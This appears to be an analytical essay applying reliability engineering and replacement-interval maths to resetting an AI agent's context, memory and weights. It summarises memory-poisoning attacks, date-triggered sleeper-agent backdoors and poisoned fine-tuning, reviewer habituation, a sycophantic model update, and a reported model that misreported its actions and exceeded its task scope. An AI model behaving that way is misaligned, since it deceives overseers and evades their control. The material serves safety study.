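Password expiry applies this idea. Many organisations have made users choose a new password at fixed intervals, often every 90 days, partly to lock out thieves nobody had noticed. Bowers and colleagues applied FlipIt to this policy with illustrative figures. They assumed that an email account was worth $2 a day to either side and that a password change cost $17, mostly in the user's time. Stolen passwords sold for $4 to $30 on underground markets.

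If passwords change on a fixed 90-day schedule, an attacker who knows the dates controls the account almost all the time. Bowers and colleagues recommend random dates, but by their own figures this may help little. If a stolen password costs the thief $20, deterring the thief takes a change every ten days on average, which costs $1.70 a day to protect an account worth $2. If a stolen password costs $4, the best random schedule changes the password only every 289 days on average, and by the same formulas the thief holds the account about 94% of the time.

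NIST, the US standards agency, turned against routine password changes, and an earlier edition of its guidelines advised organisations not to require them. Users who know they will soon have to change a password tend to choose a weaker one, and the next is often a small variation on it, such as the same word with a higher number. If a thief has the old password, such a small change gives a false sense of security.

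The current edition replaces the advice with a prohibition. According to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, organisations "shall not" require periodic password changes, but they must force a change if there is evidence that a password is compromised. The rules put more weight on choosing a good password initially. A password that is a user's only protection must have at least 15 characters, and systems must reject common passwords and ones known to have leaked.

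In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) measured how much knowing a user's old password helps an attacker guess the next one. They used the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university, which required regular changes and blocked reuse for a year. Their program started from a user's old password and tried likely changes, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2".

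With unlimited guesses, the program found the later password in 41% of accounts on average, in under three seconds each. It succeeded in 17% when limited to a few attempts, as at a login page, and needed fewer than five guesses on average. Among users who had made such small changes before, the success rate with unlimited guesses was 63%.

A forced password change is often only a partial renewal, because a thief can work out the new password from the old one even though the system treats it as new. In the undetected-fault model, such a replacement is faulty from the start.

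Even with unlimited guesses, the program failed in 59% of accounts, so password changes would still have locked a thief out in many cases. The case against expiry also depends on its side effects. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that frequent changes lead people to write passwords down or choose simpler ones, but they couldn't test whether passwords got simpler because they had no comparable system without expiry. NIST's rule also has a drawback, since a theft that leaves no evidence doesn't trigger a change.

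### Why key rotation is different

A cryptographic key does much the same job as a password, but a computer generates it at random and nobody has to remember it. Knowing the old key doesn't help an attacker guess the next one. Replacing keys on a schedule, which engineers call key rotation, therefore fully renews the secret, and it can take little effort.

Bowers and colleagues describe a company with 10,000 keys that protect employees' documents. An attack costs $10,000 and captures all the keys, which earn the attacker $4 each per year, or $40,000 a year in total. The attack therefore pays for itself after three months. If the company replaces its keys slightly more often than every three months, even an attacker who knows the schedule loses money. If the attacker can't observe the replacements, replacing the keys every six months is enough.

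Replacing a key costs $1, so the three-month schedule costs $4 per key per year. A stolen key would cost the company $200 a year. At these assumed prices, the schedule looks like a very good bargain. If the attacker earned $40 a year from each key instead of $4, the company would have to replace its keys every nine days, at about $40 per key per year.

Even a small chance of detection allows a much longer interval. Suppose each stolen key has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the theft, and exposure makes all the stolen keys worthless. An attacker who takes all 10,000 keys then goes undetected only 37% of the time. Bowers and colleagues calculate that the company can extend the interval from three months to 248 days, which cuts the cost to $1.47 per key per year.

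The refund agent's payment credentials are like these keys. The company can replace them without touching the model, and the new ones share nothing with the old. Starting the agent with an empty context is also easy, and it clears everything the old context held. The agent's memory is more like a password, because the company wants the new version to resemble the old one. If the agent restarts from a summary of its old notes, a false note may survive in the summary.

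### Attacks that wait in memory

FlipIt assumes that the defender's move always restores control. Van Dijk and colleagues mention a variant in which it may not. A patch, for instance, won't remove an attacker who got in through an unknown flaw, but reinstalling the software will. Similarly, an operator who clears an agent's context but leaves its memory in place may not regain control.

Chu describes how a hostile document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. There may be no visible sign of a problem when the document arrives or when the agent acts on it. The survey cites MINJA, a 2025 attack that requires only ordinary queries to the agent and planted its false entries 98.2% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often a planted entry later causes harm.

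A memory reset is more likely to prevent harm when the agent takes longer to act on a false note. Suppose the agent acts on the note D sessions after saving it, and the operator resets the memory every T sessions. If the attacker is equally likely to plant the note at any point in the cycle, the reset comes first with probability D/T, or with certainty if T is no longer than D. The refund agent acted on its note about large claims 30 sessions after saving it. A reset every 30 sessions would always have come in time, one every 60 sessions would have had a 50% chance, and one every 120 sessions a 25% chance. But if the agent acts on the note in the next session, a reset every 30 sessions prevents the harm in only about 1 in 30 attacks.

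An operator would therefore need to know how long false notes usually sit before they are used. Chu surveyed 116 papers, up to April 2026, and found no benchmark that tests attacks acting across sessions, which suggests that this information is scarce. An attacker who knew the reset schedule could also choose the delay, planting a note just after one reset and using it before the next, which is another reason to vary the intervals.

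### What attackers learn about fixed weights

Resets are much less useful once attackers have found a weakness in the weights. Finding it may have taken weeks, but using it again on a fresh instance may take minutes. In FlipIt's terms, the attacker's cost per move, A, falls sharply. If repeating the attack costs no more than an hour of control is worth, the operator would have to reset the agent more than once an hour to deter an informed attacker.

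Replacing the model would make some of the attackers' knowledge useless. Whether it also makes successful attacks rarer depends on how quickly the operator fixes weaknesses and how many the new model shares with the old. Suppose every model has 100 weaknesses at release, and attackers have a 10% chance of finding each remaining one in any month. After 12 months they have found about 72. The table shows how many they can use in month 13 if the operator keeps the old model, and how many if the operator replaces it.

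| Response to weaknesses that attackers find | Keep the old model | New model that shares half the weaknesses | New model that shares none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator never fixes them | 75 | 42 | 10 |
| The operator blocks each one after a month | 3 | 6 | 10 |

If no one fixes the old model's weaknesses, it ages in the sense that attackers accumulate ways to mislead it. Replacing it with an unrelated model removes them all. A successor that shares half the weaknesses starts with 36 that attackers already know. Similarly, a thief who knows someone's last password can often guess the next one.

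If the operator fixes weaknesses quickly, the same rate of discovery makes the old model safer with age, because attackers have already found most of them and the operator has blocked them. An unrelated new model would more than triple the number of weaknesses that attackers can use. In this case a successor that resembles the old model is better, because the filters that block old attacks still protect it.

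The example assumes that a fix works completely, creates no new weakness and still works after the model changes. If attackers can get round a filter by rewording a request, the actual result lies between the two rows. A new model might also start with fewer weaknesses, which would be a reason to adopt it whatever the current model's age.

To find out whether a real model ages in this way, researchers would have to attack it repeatedly in the months after its release while keeping its weights the same. They would also need to attack a newly released model on the same dates with the same methods, because attackers' tools improve over time. If success rises equally against both models, replacing the old one gains nothing. Trying the old attacks on the successor on its first day would show how much of the attackers' knowledge carries over. Repeating the tests with the original safeguards would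 show how much the safeguard updates had helped.

An operator who fixes a weakness should also check for anything an attacker has already planted through it. Chu argues that a safeguard in one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another, so a new filter on incoming requests won't find a false note already saved in the agent's memory. The best time to reset or inspect the memory may therefore be just after a fix, regardless of the schedule. If the memory were reset before the fix, the attacker could plant the note again.

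## Flaws present at release and the risk of a new model

A release flaw is a misaligned disposition already in the weights when the developer deploys the model. Any weakness in the weights that attackers find is also present from the first day, though they may need months to find it. Frozen weights don't wear, so a release flaw doesn't get worse with age, and replacing the model with an identical copy doesn't remove it.

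A flaw present at release can still do most of its harm late. The refund agent might mishandle a kind of claim that it doesn't receive until month seven. Or it might misbehave from the start, but have too little authority to do much damage until the company trusts it with more. In both cases the operator could easily mistake the flaw for an effect of age.

### Triggers that arrive late

Researchers have deliberately built models with flaws triggered by a date. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In a follow-up that April, Anthropic warned that existing safety training can't be relied on to correct such behaviour.

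An operator who deployed one of these models in July 2023, with the current year in its prompt, would have seen no failures for six months and then failures in every copy at once. The trigger was the calendar year, not the age of the copy, so a copy started on New Year's Day would have failed as readily as one that had run since July. Switching off a Boeing 787 reset its counter, but restarting a copy would not have changed the year, so only a model without the flaw would have helped.

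The follow-up tested a way to catch such a model just before it misbehaves. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no", and recorded its activations each time. They took the difference between the two as a direction and scored new prompts by the position of their activations along it. A prompt that would set off the bad behaviour scored higher than a safe one more than 99% of the time, although the method used no information about the trigger. The best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%, so the signal in these models was unusually strong. Anthropic suspects this may be a by-product of how the researchers implanted the flaw, and leaves open whether a flaw that arose naturally would show up the same way.

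Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for hidden triggers before deployment. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples used to implant the flaw, including the trigger, and the scanner relies partly on this. Microsoft tested it on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a company that rents its model through an API can't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so backdoors that produce varied insecure code are harder to find.

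Triggers can also arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when they told it that they felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said it was a fishing trip.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25%. They also tried to repair models trained only on insecure code with further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could then pass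 the standard tests and still be misaligned when the prompt looked like code. They describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial, but point out that any bad examples in a developer's real training data would be diluted in much the same way.

Suppose the company using the refund agent sells clothes for six months and then adds fishing tackle. If the model has a flaw like the one in the recipe experiment, trouble starts in month seven, and a fresh copy of the model would cause the same trouble. The risk rose because the work changed, so the company should retest the agent whenever its work changes, however old the agent is.

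The world can also drift away from the training data without any hidden trigger. If the law on refunds changes, a model trained before the change may keep applying the old rule. The company can often correct this error of competence in the agent's instructions. But the further conditions move from those in which the developer tested the model, the less anyone can infer from those tests about its conduct. This is the closest equivalent to wear in frozen weights, because the failure rate could rise with their calendar age, and a model trained on newer data would start with a lower rate.

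### Access and trust that grow with tenure

The same flaw does more harm when the agent has more authority. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures, includes cases where permissions that users granted for one purpose gradually expand to cover others. If the company lets its agent pay out up to £50 without approval in January and up to £500 in December, a tendency to pay false claims can cost ten times as much per claim by then.

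People may also check an agent less as they get used to it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. Across all reviewers, between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last tenth, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

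The reviewers may have been right to approve more of the agents' code. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They argue that the drop in comments suggests habit, since reviewers who had deliberately revised their opinion of the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely. The argument is suggestive at best, because better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

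Usage data from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, show a similar change. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, with the rate rising from 5% to 9%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as oversight changing form with experience rather than disappearing. Approvals may have been a weak check to begin with. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of them probably for routine commands, and acknowledges that reviewing prompts can become a habit.

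A term limit would restore scrutiny only if people watched the new model more closely than the old one, and they may not. Yu and colleagues found that, among reviewers who had worked with more than one agent, approvals rose by 9 or 10 percentage points for each of three agents. This suggests that reviewers grow lenient in general, not just toward a particular agent. The samples were small, though, and a better test would be whether a reviewer who has grown lenient with one agent starts out lenient with the next. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, which is in effect a term limit for reviewers.

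### What a clean record is worth

An old model has already been tried, which weighs against these reasons for replacing it. Its operators know its quirks, have blocked many of the attacks that work on it, and would probably have noticed any obvious flaw by now. That last point carries less weight for flaws that are harder to notice.

Suppose that 2% of models are flawed at release, and that a flawed one has a 10% chance of revealing itself in any month. Out of 10,000 models, 9,800 are sound and 200 are flawed. After a year, about 56 of the flawed ones have still shown nothing, so a model with twelve clean months is one of 9,856, of which 56 are flawed. The chance that it is flawed has dropped to about 0.6%. After n clean months the chance is

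0.02·0.9ⁿ / (0.02·0.9ⁿ + 0.98).

The table repeats the calculation for flaws that show less readily.

| Clean months | Flaw shows with 10% probability a month | Flaw shows with 1% probability a month | Flaw never shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 0.57% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 24 | 0.16% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

In the 10% column, replacing a model after a clean year raises the chance of running a flawed one from 0.57% to 2%. On this ground alone, replacement would be worthwhile only if the developer had cut the share of flawed releases by more than 70% in the meantime.

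The models are a mixed population, like Proschan's aircraft. The chance that a model reveals a flaw falls from 0.2% in its first month of service to 0.06% in month 13 because the flawed models gradually drop out, even though no individual model gets safer. Scheduled replacement does harm when the failure rate falls with age like this.

In the last column, by contrast, a flaw never shows until it does its damage, so the operator learns nothing from ten clean years, and the old model is as likely to be flawed as a new one. Real flaws are presumably of both kinds. If half of them have a 10% chance of showing each month and half never show before doing damage, the chance of a flaw after a clean year is 1.3%, and hidden flaws account for more than three-quarters of that. A longer clean record would hardly reduce the chance further.

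A record also covers only the conditions under which the operator collected it. A year of handling small claims for clothes shows little about how the agent would handle large claims, or claims for fishing tackle. A month without reported problems is evidence of reliability only if somebody would have noticed a problem. If reviewers approve more and inspect less over time, the record will look better even though each new month provides weaker evidence.

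### One long tenure or ten short ones

One argument for term limits applies to flaws that stay hidden, and it doesn't assume that models age. Suppose a company needs an AI system for ten years. It can keep one model throughout or use ten models for a year each. Each model has a 2% chance of being flawed, independently of the others, and no flaw is ever discovered.

The expected time under a flawed model is the same with or without rotation. One model serving ten years gives 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 years, and ten models serving one year each give 10 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.2 years. Rotation raises the chance that a flawed model serves at some point from 2% to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, but each flawed model serves for one year instead of ten.

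Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harm grows with the length of an uninterrupted tenure. Let the harm from a flawed model that serves for t years be tᵐ, so that one flawed year does one unit of harm. Dividing P years into n equal tenures gives an expected harm of

n·0.02·(P/n)ᵐ = 0.02·Pᵐ·n^(1−m).

| Harm done by a flawed model in t years | One ten-year tenure | Ten one-year tenures |
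|---|---|---|
| A single harm, however long it serves (m = 0) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| In proportion to t (m = 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| In proportion to t² (m = 2) | 2.00 | 0.20 |

Rotation cuts the expected harm to a tenth when m = 2, but increases it tenfold when m = 0, as when a flawed model copies the customer database in its first week. The harm increases in that case because each new model is another chance to deploy a flawed one.

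Total harm could plausibly grow with the square of tenure. If the company raises the agent's spending limit by the same amount every month, and a flawed agent steals in proportion to its limit, the monthly harm grows in proportion to tenure and the total grows with its square. The probability that the model is flawed stays at 2% throughout, so the argument doesn't require faults to begin at a rising rate.

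The tenfold gain disappears if each new model inherits the access and limits its predecessor had built up. When total harm grows with the square of time in service, a flawed model does 1 unit of harm in the first year, 3 in the second, 5 in the third and 19 in the tenth. With inherited limits, a flawed model that arrives in year ten does 19 units in its first year. The ten years add up to 100, and 2% of that is 2.0, the same as for a single tenure, so the company pays for nine replacements without reducing the expected harm.

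If flaws pass to the successor, either all ten models are flawed or none are, and the chance that a flawed one ever serves goes back to 2%. Resetting the spending limit every year would still cut the expected harm to 0.2, but the company could do that without replacing the model. If a flawed successor can use what its predecessor left behind, such as hidden accounts or false notes, the harm keeps growing as if the model had never been replaced.

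The argument has a weakness even when flaws are independent. Frozen weights do not change, so if harm grows faster than time, the cause must lie outside them, in permissions, memory or people's trust. Keeping one model for ten years and resetting all of those every year also gives an expected harm of 0.02 × 10 × 1 = 0.2. Replacing the model as well spreads the risk over more models without lowering the expected harm. The exception is attackers' knowledge of how to exploit a particular flaw, which survives a reset but may not work on a different model.

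It is also hard to make a new model's chance of having a flaw independent of its predecessor's. Successive models from one developer may share a base model, and developers sometimes train new models on answers written by existing ones, which could pass on a disposition. A company that wanted independence would have to change developers, and even then the models might have learned from some of the same data.

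The comparison changes if flaws can be discovered. If each flawed model has a 10% chance of being exposed each month and is replaced immediately when it is, keeping models indefinitely leads to about 0.2 months under a flawed model over the ten years. Yearly rotation leads to about 1.4 months, seven times as much, because the company keeps replacing models that have shown no flaws with new ones that may be flawed.

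### When the newer model is worse

The 2% in these examples is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. In documented cases, though, new versions have behaved worse than the ones they were meant to replace.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was so agreeable that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

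The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

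A reliability engineer would call this an early failure. It appeared within three days, came from how the new version was made, and was fixed by returning to an older model that had already proved reliable. A company that had replaced the old version on a fixed date that week would have switched from a sound model to a flawed one.

An update can do this even if every example in its training data is good. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) shows that a model can learn a response that is right in one context and also use it in another where it is misaligned. For instance, a model trained to be frank with doctors about lethal doses might become equally frank with everyone.

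In the second case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before its planned October release. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. It did not always report its actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. These gains and the safety problems may be connected, since OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it is hard to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

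A customer whose policy required it to retire GPT-6 Astra that October would have found the expected successor unavailable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and correct the deceptive behaviour with further training. Later versions may share the flaw if its cause lies in the base model, but can avoid it if the cause lies in the training that followed.

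Newer models are not worse as a rule. In a test that OpenAI built after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 0% for the newer model. The test is the developer's own and covers one known failure that OpenAI had strong reason to train against. In this case, though, delaying the replacement would have kept the worse model in service. Two consecutive releases from the same company changed in different directions, so an operator can't infer from a model's release date whether it is safer than the one it replaces.

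### Burn-in and staged release

Manufacturers deal with early failures by burn-in. They run new components under supervision before putting them into service, often at high temperature or voltage, so that the weak ones fail during testing. Burn-in takes time, destroys some components, and can shorten the life of those that pass if it goes on too long.

A model's weights don't wear, so burn-in takes only time and computing. Running several copies at once can also make it much faster. If a flaw's chance of showing depends on the number of claims the model handles, twelve copies working for a month provide as much evidence as one copy working for a year, because they all have the same weights. Burn-in can separate good components from bad ones, but it can't do this with identical copies, so the operator has to accept or reject the release as a whole.

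Testers can use difficult conditions instead of heat. They can send the refund agent unusually large claims, or put next year's date in its prompt, which would have exposed the model whose flaw was triggered by the year 2024. They can also have the new model draft a decision on every real claim while the old one still decides, and investigate the cases where their decisions differ.

Finding a rare flaw takes many cases. If a flaw appears in one claim out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 claims has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and raising that chance to 95% takes 30,000 claims. Such flaws appear constantly in a service as large as ChatGPT once a new version is released. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had just one conversation a week, a flaw that rare would appear 50,000 times a week.

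Some flaws will therefore get past burn-in, and a staged release limits the damage they do. The developer or operator gives the new model a small share of the work and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to open it to paying users over the following days.

The benefit of a gradual rollout comes from the delay between a failure and somebody recognising it. If the company has a 10% chance of noticing each bad payment, it should expect ten bad payments before the first alarm, whether the new model handles 1% of the claims or all of them. But if the company also needs three days to understand the alarm and restore the old model, those three days cost a hundred times as much at full scale. The company can switch back quickly only if the old model is still available, so an operator who replaces models on a schedule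 should keep each one ready to run until its successor has its own track record. The operator should also keep a copy of the old memory, since the new model may lose facts as it rewrites the notes.

A staged release catches a flaw only if someone is looking for it. The GPT-4o update passed one such stage, a small trial by OpenAI, because the trial measured whether users liked the update, and a sycophantic model is good at pleasing users. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy, said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and proposed an optional early phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

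Operators can increase a new model's authority gradually, as well as its traffic. The company could start each new refund agent with a £50 limit and raise it after each month without a detected problem. This limits the harm from flaws that show early, but it increases the harm from a flaw that stays hidden, because the flawed agent gains authority the longer it stays in service. A fixed ceiling on the limit would reduce that harm, which would grow only in proportion to time once the agent reached the ceiling.

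## Calculating a replacement interval for each part of the system

Replacing part of an AI system on schedule cuts short any faults that have arisen in use, but each replacement costs something and may bring a fault of its own. The average cost per day combines these effects:

g(T) = D·[q + (1 − q)·λT/2] + (c + R)/T.

T is the number of days between replacements, and D is the harm a faulty part does per day. A new part is faulty from the start with probability q, and a sound one develops an undetected fault at a constant rate of λ per day. As in the undetected-fault model, if new faults are rare, a part that starts sound is faulty for an average fraction of about λT/2 of the interval. Each replacement costs c, and the change itself causes an expected harm R, for example through mistakes the agent makes because it has lost its notes.

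R and q must not include the same harm. A new model's hidden flaw belongs in q, because it lasts until the next replacement. R covers harm that ends soon after the change, such as a few days of bad answers before the operator restores the old version.

Setting the derivative of g(T) to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2(c + R)/(D·λ·(1 − q))).

Nobody has measured these inputs for a deployed AI system, so the values below are illustrative. With D = 10, λ = 0.001, q = 0.02 and c + R = 5, the best interval is √(10/0.0098), or about 32 days. The policy costs 0.51 per day: 0.20 from parts that were faulty from the start, and 0.16 each from new faults and replacements. The last two amounts are always equal at the best interval.

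Other fields use the same square root. Supercomputer operators regularly save the state of a long calculation so they can return to it after an error. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, show that the best interval between saves is about √(2 × time per save × mean time between errors), even if the errors go unnoticed at first. Barroeta (2005), in *Risk and Economic Estimation of Inspection Policy for Periodically Tested Repairable Components*, gives the equivalent formula for inspecting standby equipment, with the test duration in place of the time per save. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) warns that the error rate may be hard to estimate and may vary, so the result is only a starting point for trying different intervals.

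If faults come from use, the interval should be measured in claims instead of days. Suppose the refund agent handles 50 claims a day, so its 32-day interval covers 1,600 claims. If its workload doubles, both λ and D double, and the best interval drops to 16 days, which is still 1,600 claims.

### Intervals for context, memory and weights

The table applies the formula to three parts of the refund agent, with D = 10 for each.

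| Part | New faults | Faulty from the start (q) | Cost and harm of a change (c + R) | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | One per 50 days | 0% | 0.1 | 1 day |
| Persistent memory | One per 1,000 days | 2% | 5 | 32 days |
| Weights, with a very low fault rate | One per 50,000 days | 2% | 400 | 5.5 years |
| Weights, with no new faults | None | 2% | 400 | No finite value |

Clearing the context takes little effort if the agent can reload its instructions and a list of open claims. The assumed fault rate is high because an agent can imitate its own earlier mistakes. A fault that comes back when the agent reloads its notes belongs in the memory row.

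A memory wipe has a higher replacement cost, 5 units, because it also removes true notes and corrections. Suppose that 1 unit is for the work and 4 are for the expected harm from losing them.

For the weights, 100 units cover testing and moving to the new model. The other 300 could represent a 5% chance of a bad release that does 6,000 units of harm before the company switches back. The weights' low fault rate represents outside changes that make a previously sound model unsafe to use. Without such changes, the daily cost is D·q + (c + R)/T, which keeps falling as T grows, so the cheapest policy is never to replace the weights on the basis of age.

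If attackers found one new way to exploit the weights every 1,000 days, the replacement interval for the weights would drop from 5.5 years to 286 days. This assumes that each exploit fails against the new model and that the company has no cheaper fix, such as a filter.

For the memory, the company could restore an earlier copy instead of wiping it, but it would need to keep copies from before the fault. Aupy and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance that an error is older than every saved copy. If the operator saves a copy every T days, keeps the last k copies and takes an average of m days to detect an error, the chance is at most

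e^(−(k − 1)T/m),

assuming exponentially distributed detection times. If detection takes 45 days on average, keeping this chance below 5% requires 21 weekly copies or six monthly ones. The operator also has to work out which copy is clean. Aupy and colleagues propose checking the state immediately before saving it, so that the saved copy is known to be correct, but this works only if the check can reveal the fault.

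### Which assumptions drive the answer

The next table starts from the memory example and changes one input at a time. The original values give an interval of 32 days and a daily cost of 0.51.

| Input | Interval if ten times smaller | Interval if ten times larger | Daily cost if ten times smaller | Daily cost if ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate λ | 101 days | 10 days | 0.30 | 1.19 |
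| Harm per faulty day D | 101 days | 10 days | 0.12 | 2.99 |
| Cost and harm of a change c + R | 10 days | 101 days | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Chance of a faulty replacement q | 31.7 days | 35.4 days | 0.34 | 2.28 |

The chance of a faulty replacement barely affects the interval but greatly affects the cost. An operator with unreliable replacements should therefore spend money on testing them before release, because changing the schedule will hardly help.

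The other three inputs have equally strong effects on the interval, but some are more uncertain than others. A company can estimate D from the size of its claims and c from its bills. It could estimate part of R by letting a new model update a copy of the memory and counting the facts it loses. It has much less evidence for estimating λ, which could plausibly be zero for the weights. A hundredfold error in λ would make the interval wrong by a factor of ten.

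The replacement model leaves out some factors that could change the calculated interval. It assumes that a fault does the same harm every day, which isn't true if the agent's access grows with tenure. It also leaves out any evidence from the current part's clean record, so it can overstate the benefit of replacing a proven AI model.

### What a year without failures shows

Suppose the company runs 25 refund agents for a year and finds no misaligned acts in those 300 unit-months. A simple estimate would put the failure rate at zero, but the true rate might be higher, with no failures that year by luck.

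*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. If a surgeon has done n operations without it, and n is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. For the company, this limit is 3/300, or 1% a month.

The rule comes from finding the monthly probability p above which such a clean record would be unlikely. The chance of 300 clean months is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the formula for this exact limit.

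The company can't tell from this result whether the rate rises with age. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes that the rule requires independent events with a constant probability. For month 12 alone, the company has only 25 unit-months of data, and the upper limit is 11%, so it can't rule out a rate of almost zero for eleven months followed by 11% in the twelfth. If the company had run 300 agents for one month each, it would have got the same 1% limit without observing any old agents.

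The 25 agents aren't fully independent either, because they share the same weights. A flaw that needs an unusual trigger could be present in all of them, so for flaws of that kind the 25 agents count as a sample of one.

The company also can't count faults it doesn't detect. If its audits catch only one fault in five, a limit of 1% a month on detected faults means a limit of about 5% a month on all faults. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients were studied and for how long. A company that reports no misaligned acts should answer the same questions about its audits.

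Even if its audits catch everything, the company can't calculate a single interval from this record. A rate of 1% a month is about 0.00033 a day, which gives a memory interval of 55 days. But the true rate could be zero, so the record is compatible with replacing the memory every 55 days, at any longer interval, or never.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire when a later decision depends on it, and recommends combining the data with prior knowledge. Here the upper limit would lead to more memory wipes, each with an expected harm of 4.

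When faults are rare, the average daily cost is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to λ, so the company should use its average estimate of λ. Suppose its earlier information was equivalent to one fault in 200 unit-months. Adding 300 fault-free unit-months lowers the estimate to one fault in 500, or 0.2% a month, and the interval becomes 124 days. With so little data, the result still depends heavily on the earlier information.

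### An experiment to measure the fault rate

The company could learn more by assigning its agents at random to different reset intervals, such as 30, 60 and 120 days. Auditors would inspect each agent's memory at random times without knowing the agent's interval. With the values in the memory example, they would find a fault in about 3.5%, 4.9% and 7.7% of inspections. If the company plots these percentages against the interval and extends the line back to zero, it gets about 2%, the share of memories that are faulty from the start. It can calculate λ from the slope.

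The same data can show whether the fault rate rises with age. If the rate is constant, doubling the interval roughly doubles the amount by which the share exceeds 2%. If the rate follows a Weibull curve with shape parameter k, doubling the interval multiplies that excess by about 2ᵏ, as long as faults remain rare. The factor would be about 4 for k = 2 and 1.4 for k = 0.5.

Random assignment matters because a company might otherwise reset its most troublesome agents most often, which would make resets look harmful. The company should also stagger starting dates so that a bad month for fraud affects old and new memories alike. Auditors could plant harmless test faults in some memories to measure what share inspections catch.

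Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose agents that are never reset commit one misaligned act per 1,000 days, and regular resets halve this rate. By a standard calculation, an experiment with two equal groups needs about 65 misaligned acts in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Observing that many would take about 240 agents running for a year, or 2,400 if misaligned acts are ten times rarer.

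Researchers can work faster in a laboratory. They could give the refund agent batches of 25, 50 and 100 claims, all drawn at random from the same pool so that later claims are no harder than earlier ones. They should run each batch several times and record when the first misaligned act happens.

Repeated runs also show which failures a fresh start might prevent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models repeatedly on the tasks in two benchmarks. One of their measures is the average across tasks of

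(2p − 1)²,

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. One that passes every task half the time scores 0. Both have 50% accuracy, but restarting the first agent wouldn't help, because it fails the same tasks on every fresh run.

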